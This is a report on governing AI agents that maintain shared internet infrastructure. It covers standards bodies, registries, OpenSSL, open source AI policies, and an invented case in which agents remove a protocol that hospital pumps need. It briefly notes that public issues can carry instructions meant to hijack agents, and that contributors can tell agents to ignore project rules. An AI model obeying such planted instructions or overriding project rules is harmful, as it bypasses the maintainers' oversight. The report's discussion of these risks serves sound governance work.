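# Governing AI Agents That Maintain Shared Internet Infrastructure

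## What would it mean for AI agents to maintain shared internet infrastructure?

Shared internet infrastructure is the set of protocols, registries and widely reused code that many independent networks and products depend on. No one owns all of it. Standards bodies, non-profit registries and open source projects each maintain a part, and people have always made the decisions. AI agents now do some of the work. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a code repository or an email account. As of December 2026, no group of agents governs any core part of the internet. If one did, the people affected would want to know why they should accept its decisions, who would be accountable for them and how anyone could dispute them. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the human institutions that maintain the infrastructure today,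 which have a mixed record.

### Protocols, registries and reused code

A protocol is an agreed set of rules by which machines exchange data. Transport Layer Security (TLS), for example, sets out how a browser and a web server encrypt the data they exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, publishes TLS and many of the internet's other core protocols. Anyone may take part, and *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) names individuals, rather than companies or governments, as the IETF's basic unit. The IETF works by rough consensus, which means a group may proceed once it has dealt with objections, even if some people still disagree. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for web technologies through consensus among its members, its staff and the public (W3C, 2023).

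A registry records who holds a name or a number, so that no two parties use the same one. When a hospital obtains a block of internet addresses, one of five regional registries records it as the holder. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates the domain name system and the overall pool of addresses. The rules for recognising a regional registry date from 2001. ASO AC (2026), the council that works on global address policy, wants them to cover cases where a registry can no longer serve its users. The council finished its third draft of new rules in July 2026, according to APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026).

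Reused code is software that developers build into their programs instead of writing their own. One example is OpenSSL, an open source library that carries out the TLS protocol. *OpenSSL 4.0 encrypts what TLS previously revealed*, from heise online, lists web servers, operating systems and network devices among the products that contain it. In such projects, maintainers have the authority to accept and release changes, while a foundation often manages the money, trademarks or legal affairs. OpenSSL's bylaws let maintainers, called committers, put changes into the code. Two companies with elected boards, a Foundation for non-commercial users and a Corporation for commercial ones, share the larger decisions, including when to end support.

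Adopting shared standards, registries and code is mostly voluntary. The IETF doesn't order anyone to use a standard or police its use. Networks rely on the same registries because an address is useless to both parties if two claim it. Users of open source code can stay on an old version or make a fork, a separate copy that they control and develop themselves. Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, adds that a voluntary standard can still feel compulsory once everyone a company wants to communicate with expects it. For example, someone who runs a website has to work with the browsers people have.

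Nottingham also argues that voluntary adoption is valuable because it provides a second test of a standard, after the standards body's own. For every success like HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, hundreds of others never caught on. Because the market can reject a bad standard, the process for writing standards can stay fairly light. That argument assumes that adopters are free to refuse a change. If the same agents wrote a change and installed it across their operators' products, much of the second test would disappear. Nottingham worries that governments will make standards compulsory before anyone has tried them out, and automation could have a similar effect without any law.

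### Agents, operators and collectives

Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an AI agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which a language model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the process repeats. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that "agent" has another meaning in law. A legal agent has authority to act for someone else and may bind that person. Calling software an agent does not give it that authority.

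An agent usually has an operator and a model developer. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and permissions. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on. If a bank uses a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude to work on an encryption library, the bank is the operator and Anthropic is the model developer. The bank can cut off the agent's access to the code, but only Anthropic can retrain the model, and Anthropic may know nothing about the library.

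An agent collective is a group of agents, run by several organisations, whose combined actions determine what happens to a shared resource. The agents need not exchange messages, since one agent's change to a codebase alters what the next agent finds there. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected their agents to one another, though they noted that agents working for different people could already interact through shared documents and code. In this report, agents "agree" on a change when each one submits an approval, whether or not they share a purpose.

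A single company can set permissions for all its agents, read all their logs and stop them all, however many it runs. Reid and colleagues call this unilateral reach, and it does not extend to another organisation's agents. Suppose a bank's agent and a phone maker's agent jointly approve a faulty change. The bank can halt its own agent, but the phone maker's carries on. The records are split between two separate systems, and neither company can undo the released change alone. Involving two companies also does not guarantee independent review, because both agents may run on the same model and miss the same fault.

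For settings like this, Reid and colleagues look to a framework that all the participants accept. One of their examples is an open source project where many contributors use agents, all under the same licence and contribution agreement, and the maintainers review the contributions. This model is reasonable while the maintainers are people, but if agents are given the maintainers' powers, the party that was meant to apply the rules is gone. The framework also binds only those who joined it, while a change to infrastructure affects many people who did not, and better rules among the participants would not fix that.

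### Four levels of delegation

How serious these problems are depends on how much authority the agents have. In the table below, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer may merge (accept) or reject.

| Level | What agents do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisting | Help a person write a change | Whether to submit the change, and whether to accept it |
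| 2. Proposing | Write changes and submit them, usually as pull requests | Whether to accept each change |
| 3. Merging | Review changes and merge them | Who may merge, and under what rules |
| 4. Rule-setting | Also decide the rules for merging, such as how many approvals a change needs | Only what the rules leave to them |

Standards work has the same steps. An agent could help someone draft a text, submit a draft itself, judge whether a group had reached consensus, or rewrite the procedure for judging consensus.

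Most existing scales measure something else. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) groups them by whether they measure how well the agent performs its task, the agent's role towards its user or the user's role towards the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Its "operator" is a user who steers the work throughout, a narrower sense than the one used here.) Such a scale is useful to the person who runs an agent but of little use to everyone else. An agent that works unwatched for a week might only file pull requests, which maintainers can ignore, while one that waits for its user's approval at every step might merge code into a library on which millions of devices depend.

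OpenSSL's bylaws are an example of where people now draw these lines. Any user may submit a pull request, which is the most that level 2 allows. Only committers can merge changes, and the two boards appoint committers, remove them and rule on objections to their changes. To keep the role, a committer must have written or reviewed at least ten merged changes in the previous two quarters. That takes a volunteer considerable time, but an agent could do it in an afternoon, so the boards would learn very little about an agent's commitment from its meeting the requirement. The bylaws also require a signed licence agreement from each committer, which assumes there is somebody who can sign.

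Reid and colleagues report that contributors to OpenClaw, an open source agent project, already have coding agents write much of its code, but maintainers still review it. People make the final decision on each change at level 2 but not at level 3. At level 4, they may also be unable to take back that authority.

### Four terms for judging a decision

A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. An engineer who argued against a new protocol and lost may still build it into a product, because the group heard the objection and answered it in public. In 2012 the leaders of five standards organisations, including the IETF and W3C, signed a statement of what they thought such a process needs. The requirements, which appear in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013), include open records,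 a chance to appeal and a rule that no one party dominates.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The OpenSSL Foundation and Corporation can remove a committer who merges careless changes. An agent can produce an explanation, but dismissal and liability do not deter software that an operator can restart under a new name. Reid and colleagues conclude that an AI system cannot itself be answerable, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for what it does. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, warn that this may not happen even where the technical records are good. A log could show exactly which agent merged a change while leaving it unclear which of the companies behind the agent was responsible.

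Capture means that a shared institution comes to serve one party while its formal rules stay in place. For example, one company might employ most of a project's maintainers. Anyone can still submit a change, but the maintainers accept changes within days if they help the company's product and leave others waiting for months.

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone but persists because no party gains by moving first. The long retirement of SSL version 2 comes close to a pure case. The 1996 specification of version 3 warned that version 2's opening message would be phased out "with all due haste", yet three later TLS specifications, the last from 2008, still allowed it. In 2011 the IETF published a separate document that banned programs from sending the message, and in 2018 TLS 1.3 became the first version of the main specification to include the ban. OpenSSL (2026)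 removed its last support for the message in version 4.0. Some old browsers kept sending the message by default long after almost no server needed it. A server that refused it would have turned those visitors away, so each server's owner had a reason to wait for the others.

### An invented case: the library and the hospital

The following case is invented, and later sections refer back to it. Five organisations depend on the same encryption library: a cloud company, a browser maker, a phone manufacturer, a bank and a distributor of the Linux operating system. Each runs agents that help maintain the library, and the human maintainers have gradually authorised those agents to review and merge changes. The bank's agent proposes removing support for an old protocol version, which has known weaknesses and takes work to maintain. The other four organisations' agents test the change, find no faults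 and approve it. No person reads the proposal before the release goes out.

Automatic updates install the new release on servers around the world. One of these servers, in a hospital, collects readings from infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The pumps can use only the old protocol version, so they lose their connection to the server, and nurses have to go from bed to bed to read them.

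Nothing in the case malfunctioned, and every agent stayed within its permissions. The decision may even have been right, since people have made very similar ones. In 2021, the IETF told everyone to stop using TLS 1.0 and 1.1. In *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, Moriarty and Farrell (2021) acknowledge that this would break connections with systems that could use nothing newer, and leave adopters to weigh the risks in deciding how quickly to follow. In the discussion before publication, one participant, Eliot, resisted making excuses for critical devices, arguing that being critical does not make them more secure.

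Hospitals do keep old equipment. The average infusion pump stays in service for eight to ten years, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. Healthcare Brew's *Cybersecurity concerns plague medical devices, even in 2025* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 73% of healthcare providers still used older devices with outdated operating systems. It also notes that US regulators have required security evidence since March 2023, but only for new submissions. An outdated operating system does not always mean an outdated protocol, so these figures make the invented case plausible but don't show how many devices would fail.

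In 2021, a standards body gave advice, each library project made its own decision about its code, and server operators could postpone the upgrade. In the hypothetical case, one group of agents proposes, judges and releases the change, and the updates install automatically, which removes those earlier chances to refuse or delay it.

The case raises three questions. The first is what gave the agents the right to decide it. Each agent had its operator's permission, but none of the five operators has authority over the hospital. Even OpenSSL, which has elected advisory committees, has no seat specifically for hospitals. In a presentation for the OpenSSL Corporation, Arapov and Hudson list the groups represented as academics, committers, software distributions, individuals, large businesses and small businesses.

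Each party that might be responsible for what happened can blame another. The bank's agent proposed the change, and four others approved it. One or more developers trained the models, the human maintainers gave up their authority, and the hospital let its server update itself.

The hospital has no contract with any of the five organisations. It can complain on the project's public page, but an agent may well be the first to read the message and close it. The hospital needs someone who can restore the old version, or at least order a delay, in time to make a difference on the ward.

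## What do agents already do in shared code and standards work, and what do the rules allow?

The agents in the invented case work at level 3, but practice in 2026 mostly stops at level 2, where a person still decides what to merge. Help with writing code, level 1, is now ordinary. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite an estimate that close to 30% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted coding agents by early 2026, and 76% of new ones. Level 3 exists too. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) surveys research that includes work on agent-written pull requests that merged automatically. None of the projects described below has reached level 3, or level 4, where agents would decide the rules for merging.

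### Projects that run their own agents

One of the most detailed accounts of agents maintaining shared code comes from the cloud company Vercel. Its AI SDK, an open source library for building AI applications, has over 20 million downloads a week. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the set of agents the team built to work through them. Each agent has one task, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix.

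In July, for example, a user asked for a way to block certain domains from web searches. One agent classified the request as a new feature. A second agent wrote a small test, which failed, confirming that the feature was missing, and then wrote a specification. Another agent wrote the code and ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked. A review agent approved the result and rated its risks as low or none. Grammel then read the evidence and the code, and merged the change. Anyone can post instructions meant to hijack an agent in a public issue, so each agent runs in an isolated environment that holds only the secret keys its task needs.

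After four weeks, agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests the team merged each week. They also accounted for over 75% of the issues closed in July, and open issues fell from a peak of 1,022 to 844 by early August. These figures cover a short period and come from a company reporting on a system that runs on its own products. Grammel and Dodds don't report what happened to the backlog of pull requests, or how many of the closed issues were fixed. Closing an issue changes no code, but it may be the decision that matters to someone like the hospital in the invented case.

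The team also expects to hand more work to the agents. It keeps asking whether they have improved enough to take over the steps it has deliberately kept manual.

Other maintainers run their own agents and have stopped accepting changes from outsiders. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a framework for building agents, which automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing library tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. Grammel said in a video that the Vercel team trusts an agent setup with a record of fixing a certain kind of bug, and that reviewing its work takes less time than reviewing the community's. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* explains that projects can switch off pull requests entirely and let only collaborators open issues. It adds that the database SQLite accepts bug reports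 but no outside code, and that agents are not the reason for this policy.

In a project like Flue, outsiders can ask for a change but cannot propose one, while the maintainers' agents do both. Outsiders can still fork the project, but their influence within it now depends on how the maintainers have set up the agents that read their requests.

### Gains and costs for maintainers

Maintainers who use agents report large gains. Ben Balter wrote WP Document Revisions, a plugin for the publishing system WordPress, as a student in 2011. It now runs on more than 2,000 sites, and the UK Ministry of Justice builds on it. Balter made seven commits (recorded changes to the code) in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026, the project had 756 commits by early November, including 478 by agents working for him. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) reports reading every change. Fred Schott, who created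 the web framework Astro, told MacManus that for five years issues had come in faster than the team could handle them. With agents, the team reversed that trend within about six months. The agents now reproduce a bug and get the user to confirm a fix before a maintainer looks at it.

Outside contributions have also improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, involve AI. Early ones patched symptoms and weren't worth merging. Most are now close enough to be a useful start, and each one is evidence that someone using the library ran into a real problem. Some contributors, however, paste the maintainer's review comments into a chatbot and post the reply. De Icaza says that even occasional encounters like this can enrage a maintainer.

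AutoGPT, an open source agent project, has a different problem because it now gets changes that work but don't fit its plans. Its maintainers put instructions for agents in the code directories where agents would read them, and they block any pull request that fails to meet their standards for automated tests. Nicholas Tindle, an engineer there, told GitHub that broken contributions have almost disappeared. More capable agents would not solve the remaining problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the project should make a change that passes every test, such as the removal of the old protocol in the invented case.

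### The pull requests that maintainers reject

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality contributions that people produce with AI in large numbers. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained words such as "slop". They removed 173 false matches by hand, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories. Until September 2025, no month had more than five. The number rose to 62 in January 2026, and from May to July it stayed between 327 and 342 a month.

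Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%, and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The sample contains only work that maintainers had already marked as bad, so the merge rate doesn't measure how well agents write code. The totals also don't show how common slop is, because many projects may reject it without using the word, and two repositories, Click and Hugging Face's Transformers, supplied about 42% of the sample.

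Only 13.9% of the pull requests disclosed the use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The rate among all AI-assisted contributions could well be higher, since maintainers have less reason to flag one that discloses AI use and follows the rules. Contributors sometimes have a reason not to disclose. De Icaza offered a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed the use of AI, and the project rejected the fix under its policy. De Icaza's team has roughly 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of the engine, which agents have made easy to maintain. A strict rule can therefore protect reviewers but also push useful work into private forks, where nobody else benefits from it.

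The study also looked at the reasons maintainers gave. The largest group, 439 pull requests, got none. (The paper's text calls this group a majority, but in its table it is about a quarter.) Maintainers said that 141 pull requests broke the project's AI policy, 122 made no sense to them, and 117 looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining, but note that some may have a policy of not replying or may discuss the matter in private. An author who hears nothing, or hears only that the work looks like AI, has no argument to answer. Only 4.1% of authors protested. The others may have agreed with the decision or cared too little about the change to argue.

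Bots closed 5.9% of the flagged pull requests, usually after simple checks, such as whether the author had filled in the project's template. A mistaken rejection is easier to reverse than a mistaken merge, which may help explain why projects have automated rejection first.

### What project policies allow

Projects have written most of their AI rules very recently. Of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised half of the 92. The researchers also found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and added 36 well-known projects and organisations for a total of 281.

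About 83% of these policies allow or encourage AI in code contributions, usually with conditions, and 15% forbid it. Two thirds of all the policies require close human involvement, which typically means that the contributor has to understand, test and be able to explain the change. Nearly half require disclosure, and 43% state that the human contributor is accountable. *You can contribute if you...* (Robles, 2026) finds similar aims behind such rules, above all protecting maintainers' scarce attention, and adds that projects want newcomers to keep learning.

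Yang and colleagues set out to explain why projects under the same pressure make different rules. Two of the researchers separately screened the 800 GitHub repositories with the most stars, a measure of popularity, and found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI contributions. They then followed links from those rules to other projects' policies, which added 30 more. The final set of 67 consists of 58 repositories and nine wider communities, with rules as they stood in February 2026. The researchers sorted the projects by the main idea behind their rules:

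- Forty projects accept AI-assisted work under special conditions. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, lets contributors use AI only as an assistant and requires them to disclose it.
- Fourteen treat AI-written code as a risk that review cannot remove. The emulator QEMU declines it because the copyright status of the output is unsettled.
- Thirteen apply their ordinary standards to everyone. The data-transfer tool curl has the same licensing and quality requirements whether or not a contributor used AI.

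The groups overlap, with 23 projects mixing two approaches. The two coders who classified the projects disagreed most often about whether a project had special rules for AI or only its usual ones. The proportions don't represent open source as a whole, because the researchers looked for projects with rules and followed the links between them.

Across the 67 projects they found twelve strategies, which they grouped by purpose.

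| Purpose | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control what comes in | Exclude some or all AI work; require disclosure; make contributors check licences and origin | The operating system NetBSD bars AI-written code without prior written approval |
| Restore responsibility and evidence | Hold a person accountable; demand proof of testing; give instructions to AI tools | Kornia, a computer vision library, wants the logs of local tests |
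| Protect reviewers' time | Limit the scope of changes; limit the queue; ban offenders; set stricter rules for security reports | Jaeger, a monitoring tool, caps the open pull requests of new contributors |
| Change the surroundings | Move or close the channel for contributions; remove rewards for bad ones | curl stopped paying for security reports |

The strategies in the last row are rarer and more drastic. curl's maintainers concluded that rewards were encouraging people to invent security problems. The Zig programming language project moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a rival host, partly because GitHub was promoting AI tools that led users to break Zig's AI ban. Codeberg's terms now forbid contributions generated by language models, according to Raskin and colleagues.

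Instructions to AI tools are the only strategy aimed at the agents themselves. The JabRef project, which develops a reference manager, tells AI tools never to commit code without human review and not to automate the submission of changes. These rules work only if the tools read and follow them. AutoGPT's experience suggests that agents often do when the instructions are in the right place, but a contributor can tell an agent to ignore them.

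### Gaps and contradictions between policies

Policies that are each reasonable can conflict. The cloud storage project Nextcloud requires an "Assisted-by" label on every commit that contains AI-assisted work. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, forbids that label. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* explains that the project wants contributors to describe their use of AI in the pull request and to name only people as authors. A contributor can learn two sets of rules, but a group of agents maintaining dozens of projects would need to track dozens. Hora and colleagues found no shared convention emerging.

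*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the policies of six organisations: the compiler project LLVM, the Python libraries SymPy and matplotlib, and the OpenInfra, Apache and Linux foundations. Manita and Amari scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload. The scores are their own judgement, and they say that independent coders should repeat the exercise, but the text of the policies is enough to support the main findings.

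Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly address agents that act without a person approving each step, and both ban them. The other four make "the contributor" responsible, which leaves open what happens when no person made the contribution. SymPy faced this problem in February 2026, when an autonomous agent submitted a change shortly after matplotlib had turned the same agent away. Manita, the paper's first author, proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy the next day and so has a stake in this account. By March, SymPy had closed the proposal without merging it, and the policy still had the gap in May.

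Apache and the Linux Foundation give detailed guidance on licensing but set no standard for human oversight, while SymPy and matplotlib do roughly the reverse. Manita and Amari see two separate concerns, legal liability for foundations and review for volunteer projects. That seems a better interpretation than ranking the policies from weak to strict.

None of the six has a working mechanism, such as a limit on submissions, to protect reviewers from high volume. Manita and Amari call this gap universal, but Jaeger, which is outside their sample, has a cap. Kilo Code also asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. Such limits respond to the kind of pressure curl faced before it ended its rewards for security reports. Reports were arriving at about eight times the usual rate, and none of them held up, compared with at least 15% in the past.

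### What standards bodies have said

Standards work consists largely of argument, and the debate about AI there has been more about messages than code. In February 2026, Nick Hilliard (2026) started a discussion on the IETF's general mailing list titled *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. Hilliard wrote that some people were feeding a group's discussions to a language model and pasting the answers back. A model can produce a reply in seconds, while an expert needs time and thought to deal with it, and Hilliard warned that this would burn people out in the long run. Hilliard later described people who ask a model to find three substantial problems in a draft and send the output to the list.

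Brian Carpenter (2026) proposed that anyone submitting a draft should say whether they had used AI and whether they had personally checked its output. John Levine expected the people with the worst drafts to lie, for instance because an employer pays a bonus for each published standard. George Michaelson asked what should happen if a breach is discovered only during the authors' final check before publication. If the penalty is to delay or reject the document, the IETF would have to define it carefully and would probably need to allow appeals. Job Snijders pointed out that a respected participant who sends AI-written rubbish would currently lose only their peers' respect. Anyone writing rules for agents will have to answer the same questions about proof, penalties and appeals.

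By the summer the problem had grown. Mark Nottingham's slides for an IETF meeting in Vienna, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, report that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some partly or fully autonomous bots appeared to be taking part. Until recently, the effort of writing a draft kept most unserious proposals away. Nottingham suggests that without that effort, the IETF's openness may be a weakness. The slides also present AI tools that help people catch up on a group's work, and instructions that tell an agent to let a person who can defend the text send it.

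Farrell and Feng (2026), in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, wrote their draft after a disagreement. Feng had used AI to express ideas on a mailing list, and Farrell had recognised the style and stopped reading. Farrell's objection is that a reader of such messages can't know whether the person named as the sender holds the views in them. Ignoring them like spam is then the only rational response, although Farrell admits that this will not scale. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, reads the original messages, decides on a position and only then has an AI system draft it in English. Feng checks that the draft says what was meant before sending it. (Feng also claims that AI systems cannot originate ideas. That is doubtful in 2026, but the practice doesn't depend on it.)

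The two agree that people should form their own view before turning to AI and be open about how they use it. They disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages no longer showed signs of AI use. Feng thinks a tool that learns its user's style conveys the user's thinking more faithfully. Without those signs, though, a reader in Farrell's position would have no way to tell careful use from careless use. Better models will probably remove the signs anyway. The IETF would then have to rely on people disclosing their AI use, which Levine expects to fail in the cases that matter most.

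Their draft is not binding, and Farrell doesn't expect it to become an official IETF document. *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports that opinion at the IETF has softened over the past two years, from a strong presumption against AI text to a view that careful use may help. It argues that the regional registries, which make policy in much the same way and mostly in English, should formally settle the question too.

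The W3C has gone a little further. In March 2026 its Advisory Board, which guides the organisation on strategy and process, published its first public position statement, *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*. A sceptic and an optimist wrote it. The statement recommends AI for demonstrations, tests and brainstorming names. It warns of subtle errors, leaks of confidential material and long texts that shift work from the writer to the readers, and it leaves each person responsible for what they produce. The Board endorsed the statement, but the W3C and its members did not. As of August 2026 neither the W3C nor the IETF had adopted a binding rule on the subject. That month Farrell and Feng were still calling for IETF guidelines, and they described the W3C's text as nearly as tentative as their own.

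One W3C group, the Credentials Community Group, does have a firm rule that blocks bots from its mailing list on digital credentials. In February, Filip Kolarik (2026) complained that AI-written replies were flooding the list, and Manu Sporny had warned that others may stop engaging with people who post them. In April, the chairs confirmed that the block would stay. For work on specifications, they asked members to choose between a full ban, disclosed use of models and agents with human approval, and allowing models but not autonomous agents. Alkhraishi (2026), writing for the chairs, asked why the community should spend time reading something that nobody had taken the time to write.

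Open source projects draw the same distinction between work and conversation. Hora and colleagues found that 28% of policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, nearly twice the share that forbid it in code. A reviewer can test code without knowing who wrote it, but an objection to a protocol is partly evidence of what an engineer has seen and is willing to build, and it loses that value if no engineer holds it.

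### Agents on both sides of a review

Almost all these rules require a person to take responsibility for each contribution. Kubernetes contributors must explain their changes themselves and may not have AI answer reviewers. LLVM has the same rule, which Manita and Amari consider stricter than the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The requirement works because reviewers ask questions, and if a contributor can't say why a change is safe, the reviewer learns that nobody has understood it.

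Maintainers are now using agents to review code too. Kubernetes introduced CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, to a few of its projects in mid-2026, and one of them labels pull requests with unresolved AI comments. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT examine each contribution before he reads it closely. At Vercel, one agent approves what another has written. A person still makes the final decision in all of these projects. But if a contributor's agent writes a change and answers comments from a maintainer's agent, and the maintainer merges the change on that agent's advice, there is a responsible person on each side but neither may have understood the change.

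Few policies cover agents that review or merge code. Hora and colleagues found that some projects had extended their rules to AI-generated reviews, and that the text editor project Plate tells contributors' agents to reply to its review bots. Of the six policies that Manita and Amari compared, OpenInfra's asks reviewers for extra scrutiny, but none calls for assessing risk during review, at merging or afterwards. Their own classification ranges from a person who uses AI as an aid to an agent that submits work unsupervised, and it also has no category for an agent that merges.

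In the invented case, a typical policy would require someone at the bank to understand and take responsibility for the removal of the old protocol, but nobody at the other four organisations would need to have read the change their agents approved.

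## What makes a standards decision legitimate, and would agreement among agents count?

In the invented case, five agents approved the removal of an old protocol version and nobody objected. Whether the hospital should accept the result depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Writing about the European Union in 1999, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) discusses the input and throughput legitimacy of the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI agents to outside tools, but does not assess its output legitimacy.

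### Input, throughput and output in the library case

Input legitimacy depends on whether the views of the people affected went into the decision. In the library case, five organisations contributed their views through the instructions they gave their agents, but the hospital had no input. Even if the proposal was on a public page for weeks, the hospital's technicians had no reason to watch an encryption library they had probably never heard of.

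Throughput legitimacy requires an open process and accountability from the people who run it. The agents tested the change, recorded the results and kept to their permissions, which many human reviewers don't do. But they tested only whether the code worked. No one looked for people who still relied on the old version, and those who approved its removal didn't have to give a reason.

Output legitimacy depends on whether a decision serves the people it affects, and this is the strongest argument for the agents' decision. The old version had known weaknesses, so most users of the library are safer without it, but the nurses are worse off. Across all users, the change may well do more good than harm. Agents might eventually make such choices better than human maintainers do.

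Good results may not excuse a poor process. Bucknall and colleagues consider the argument that a few powerful leaders could push security features for agent protocols through quickly. Against it, they cite Schmidt's view that a bad process can undermine both the input and the output. The hospital, for example, sees only its own loss. Without a record of the objections considered, it can't tell whether that loss was a justified sacrifice or an oversight.

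### How the IETF reaches a decision

Suppose the same proposal came to the IETF instead, as a draft telling everyone to drop the old version, and an engineer who works on infusion pumps wanted to stop it.

The engineer can join because the IETF has no members, only participants, and anyone may sign up to the mailing list of a working group, the team that handles a particular topic. The engineer speaks as an individual, and neither the pump maker nor anyone else has a vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, points out that without a membership list it is nearly impossible to determine who would be entitled to vote.

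Someone writes a draft, and the working group discusses it, mostly by email. At meetings the chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea. The hum gives a rough sense of opinion without a head count and is meant to show the chair where to start the discussion. The group is supposed to make its final decisions on the mailing list, where people who could not travel can take part.

The chair must then judge whether the group has reached rough consensus. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with the draft, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since any engineering choice will displease somebody. The pump engineer replies that many pumps can use only the old version. The group might add a transition period to the draft, or convince the engineer that a workaround exists. It might instead accept that the problem is real and decide that the gain in security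 is worth it. In that case the engineer would still object, and the chair could declare rough consensus only after judging that the group had truly considered the objection. The engineer would be entitled to a reasoned explanation and could appeal.

The number of supporters does not settle whether a group has reached consensus. Resnick describes a group in which a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, even if all hundred write in to say that the document is ready. In another of his examples, a member of a small expert group loses an argument and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to email their support for the losing design. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair may still find rough consensus for the original design.

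Giving up does not count as agreement. If an engineer who objects to a proposal gets tired and writes "do what you want", the group still has to deal with the objection. It also has to deal with the objections of two people who trade by dropping their complaints about each other's proposals.

When the chair thinks the work is finished, a working group last call gives participants a final chance to object. According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, a rewrite of the IETF's standards process was at this stage in July 2026. The document then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, whose members each oversee a technical area. The steering group holds a last call for the whole IETF and decides whether to approve publication. Adoption is voluntary, so the pump maker, the hospital and every library project can still decide whether to follow the published document.

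In practice, the IETF falls short of this description. Guidelines from 1994 equated rough consensus with the "dominant view" of the group, and Resnick wrote his 2014 document because many IETF decisions had again become hard to tell from votes. The document sets out principles but is not binding, and it concedes that many of the IETF's habits do not match them. Even at its best, the procedure is better at handling objections fairly (throughput) than at bringing in the people affected (input). It would protect the pump engineer's objection very well, but only if a pump engineer took part.

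### What running code added

David Clark gave the IETF the slogan "rough consensus and running code" in 1992. "Running code" means that a working implementation counts for more than a design on paper.

The usual evidence for running code is that TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet, defeated a rival set called OSI. OSI arguably had the better claim to input legitimacy. National standards bodies sent delegations to develop it through formal international organisations, and the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC all supported it. The delegations aimed to finish the specifications before anyone built them. Bucknall and colleagues recount that reconciling so many interests made the specifications very complex, and that it was hard to get separate products to work together. TCP/IP's developers built and tested working versions and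 revised the specifications as they learned. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

Working code added a check on argument. If an implementation failed, the group had to deal with the failure, however many people had supported the design. But TCP/IP's success over OSI is weaker evidence for the IETF's way of making decisions than the slogan suggests. TCP/IP had years of US defence funding and a growing base of users in universities. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its older protocol and left its users with TCP/IP. The IETF did not exist until 1986. OSI lost both to a better method and to an installed base that a mandate had helped to create.

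Agents would be good at producing running code, and one could build a trial version of every draft overnight and report where the text was unclear. But working code used to show both that a design worked and that somebody cared enough to spend weeks on it, while code that an agent writes in an hour shows only that the design works. It may not show that the text is clear, because agents running on the same model could fill a gap in the same way, whereas two unconnected teams would not.

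### The randomly drawn Nominating Committee

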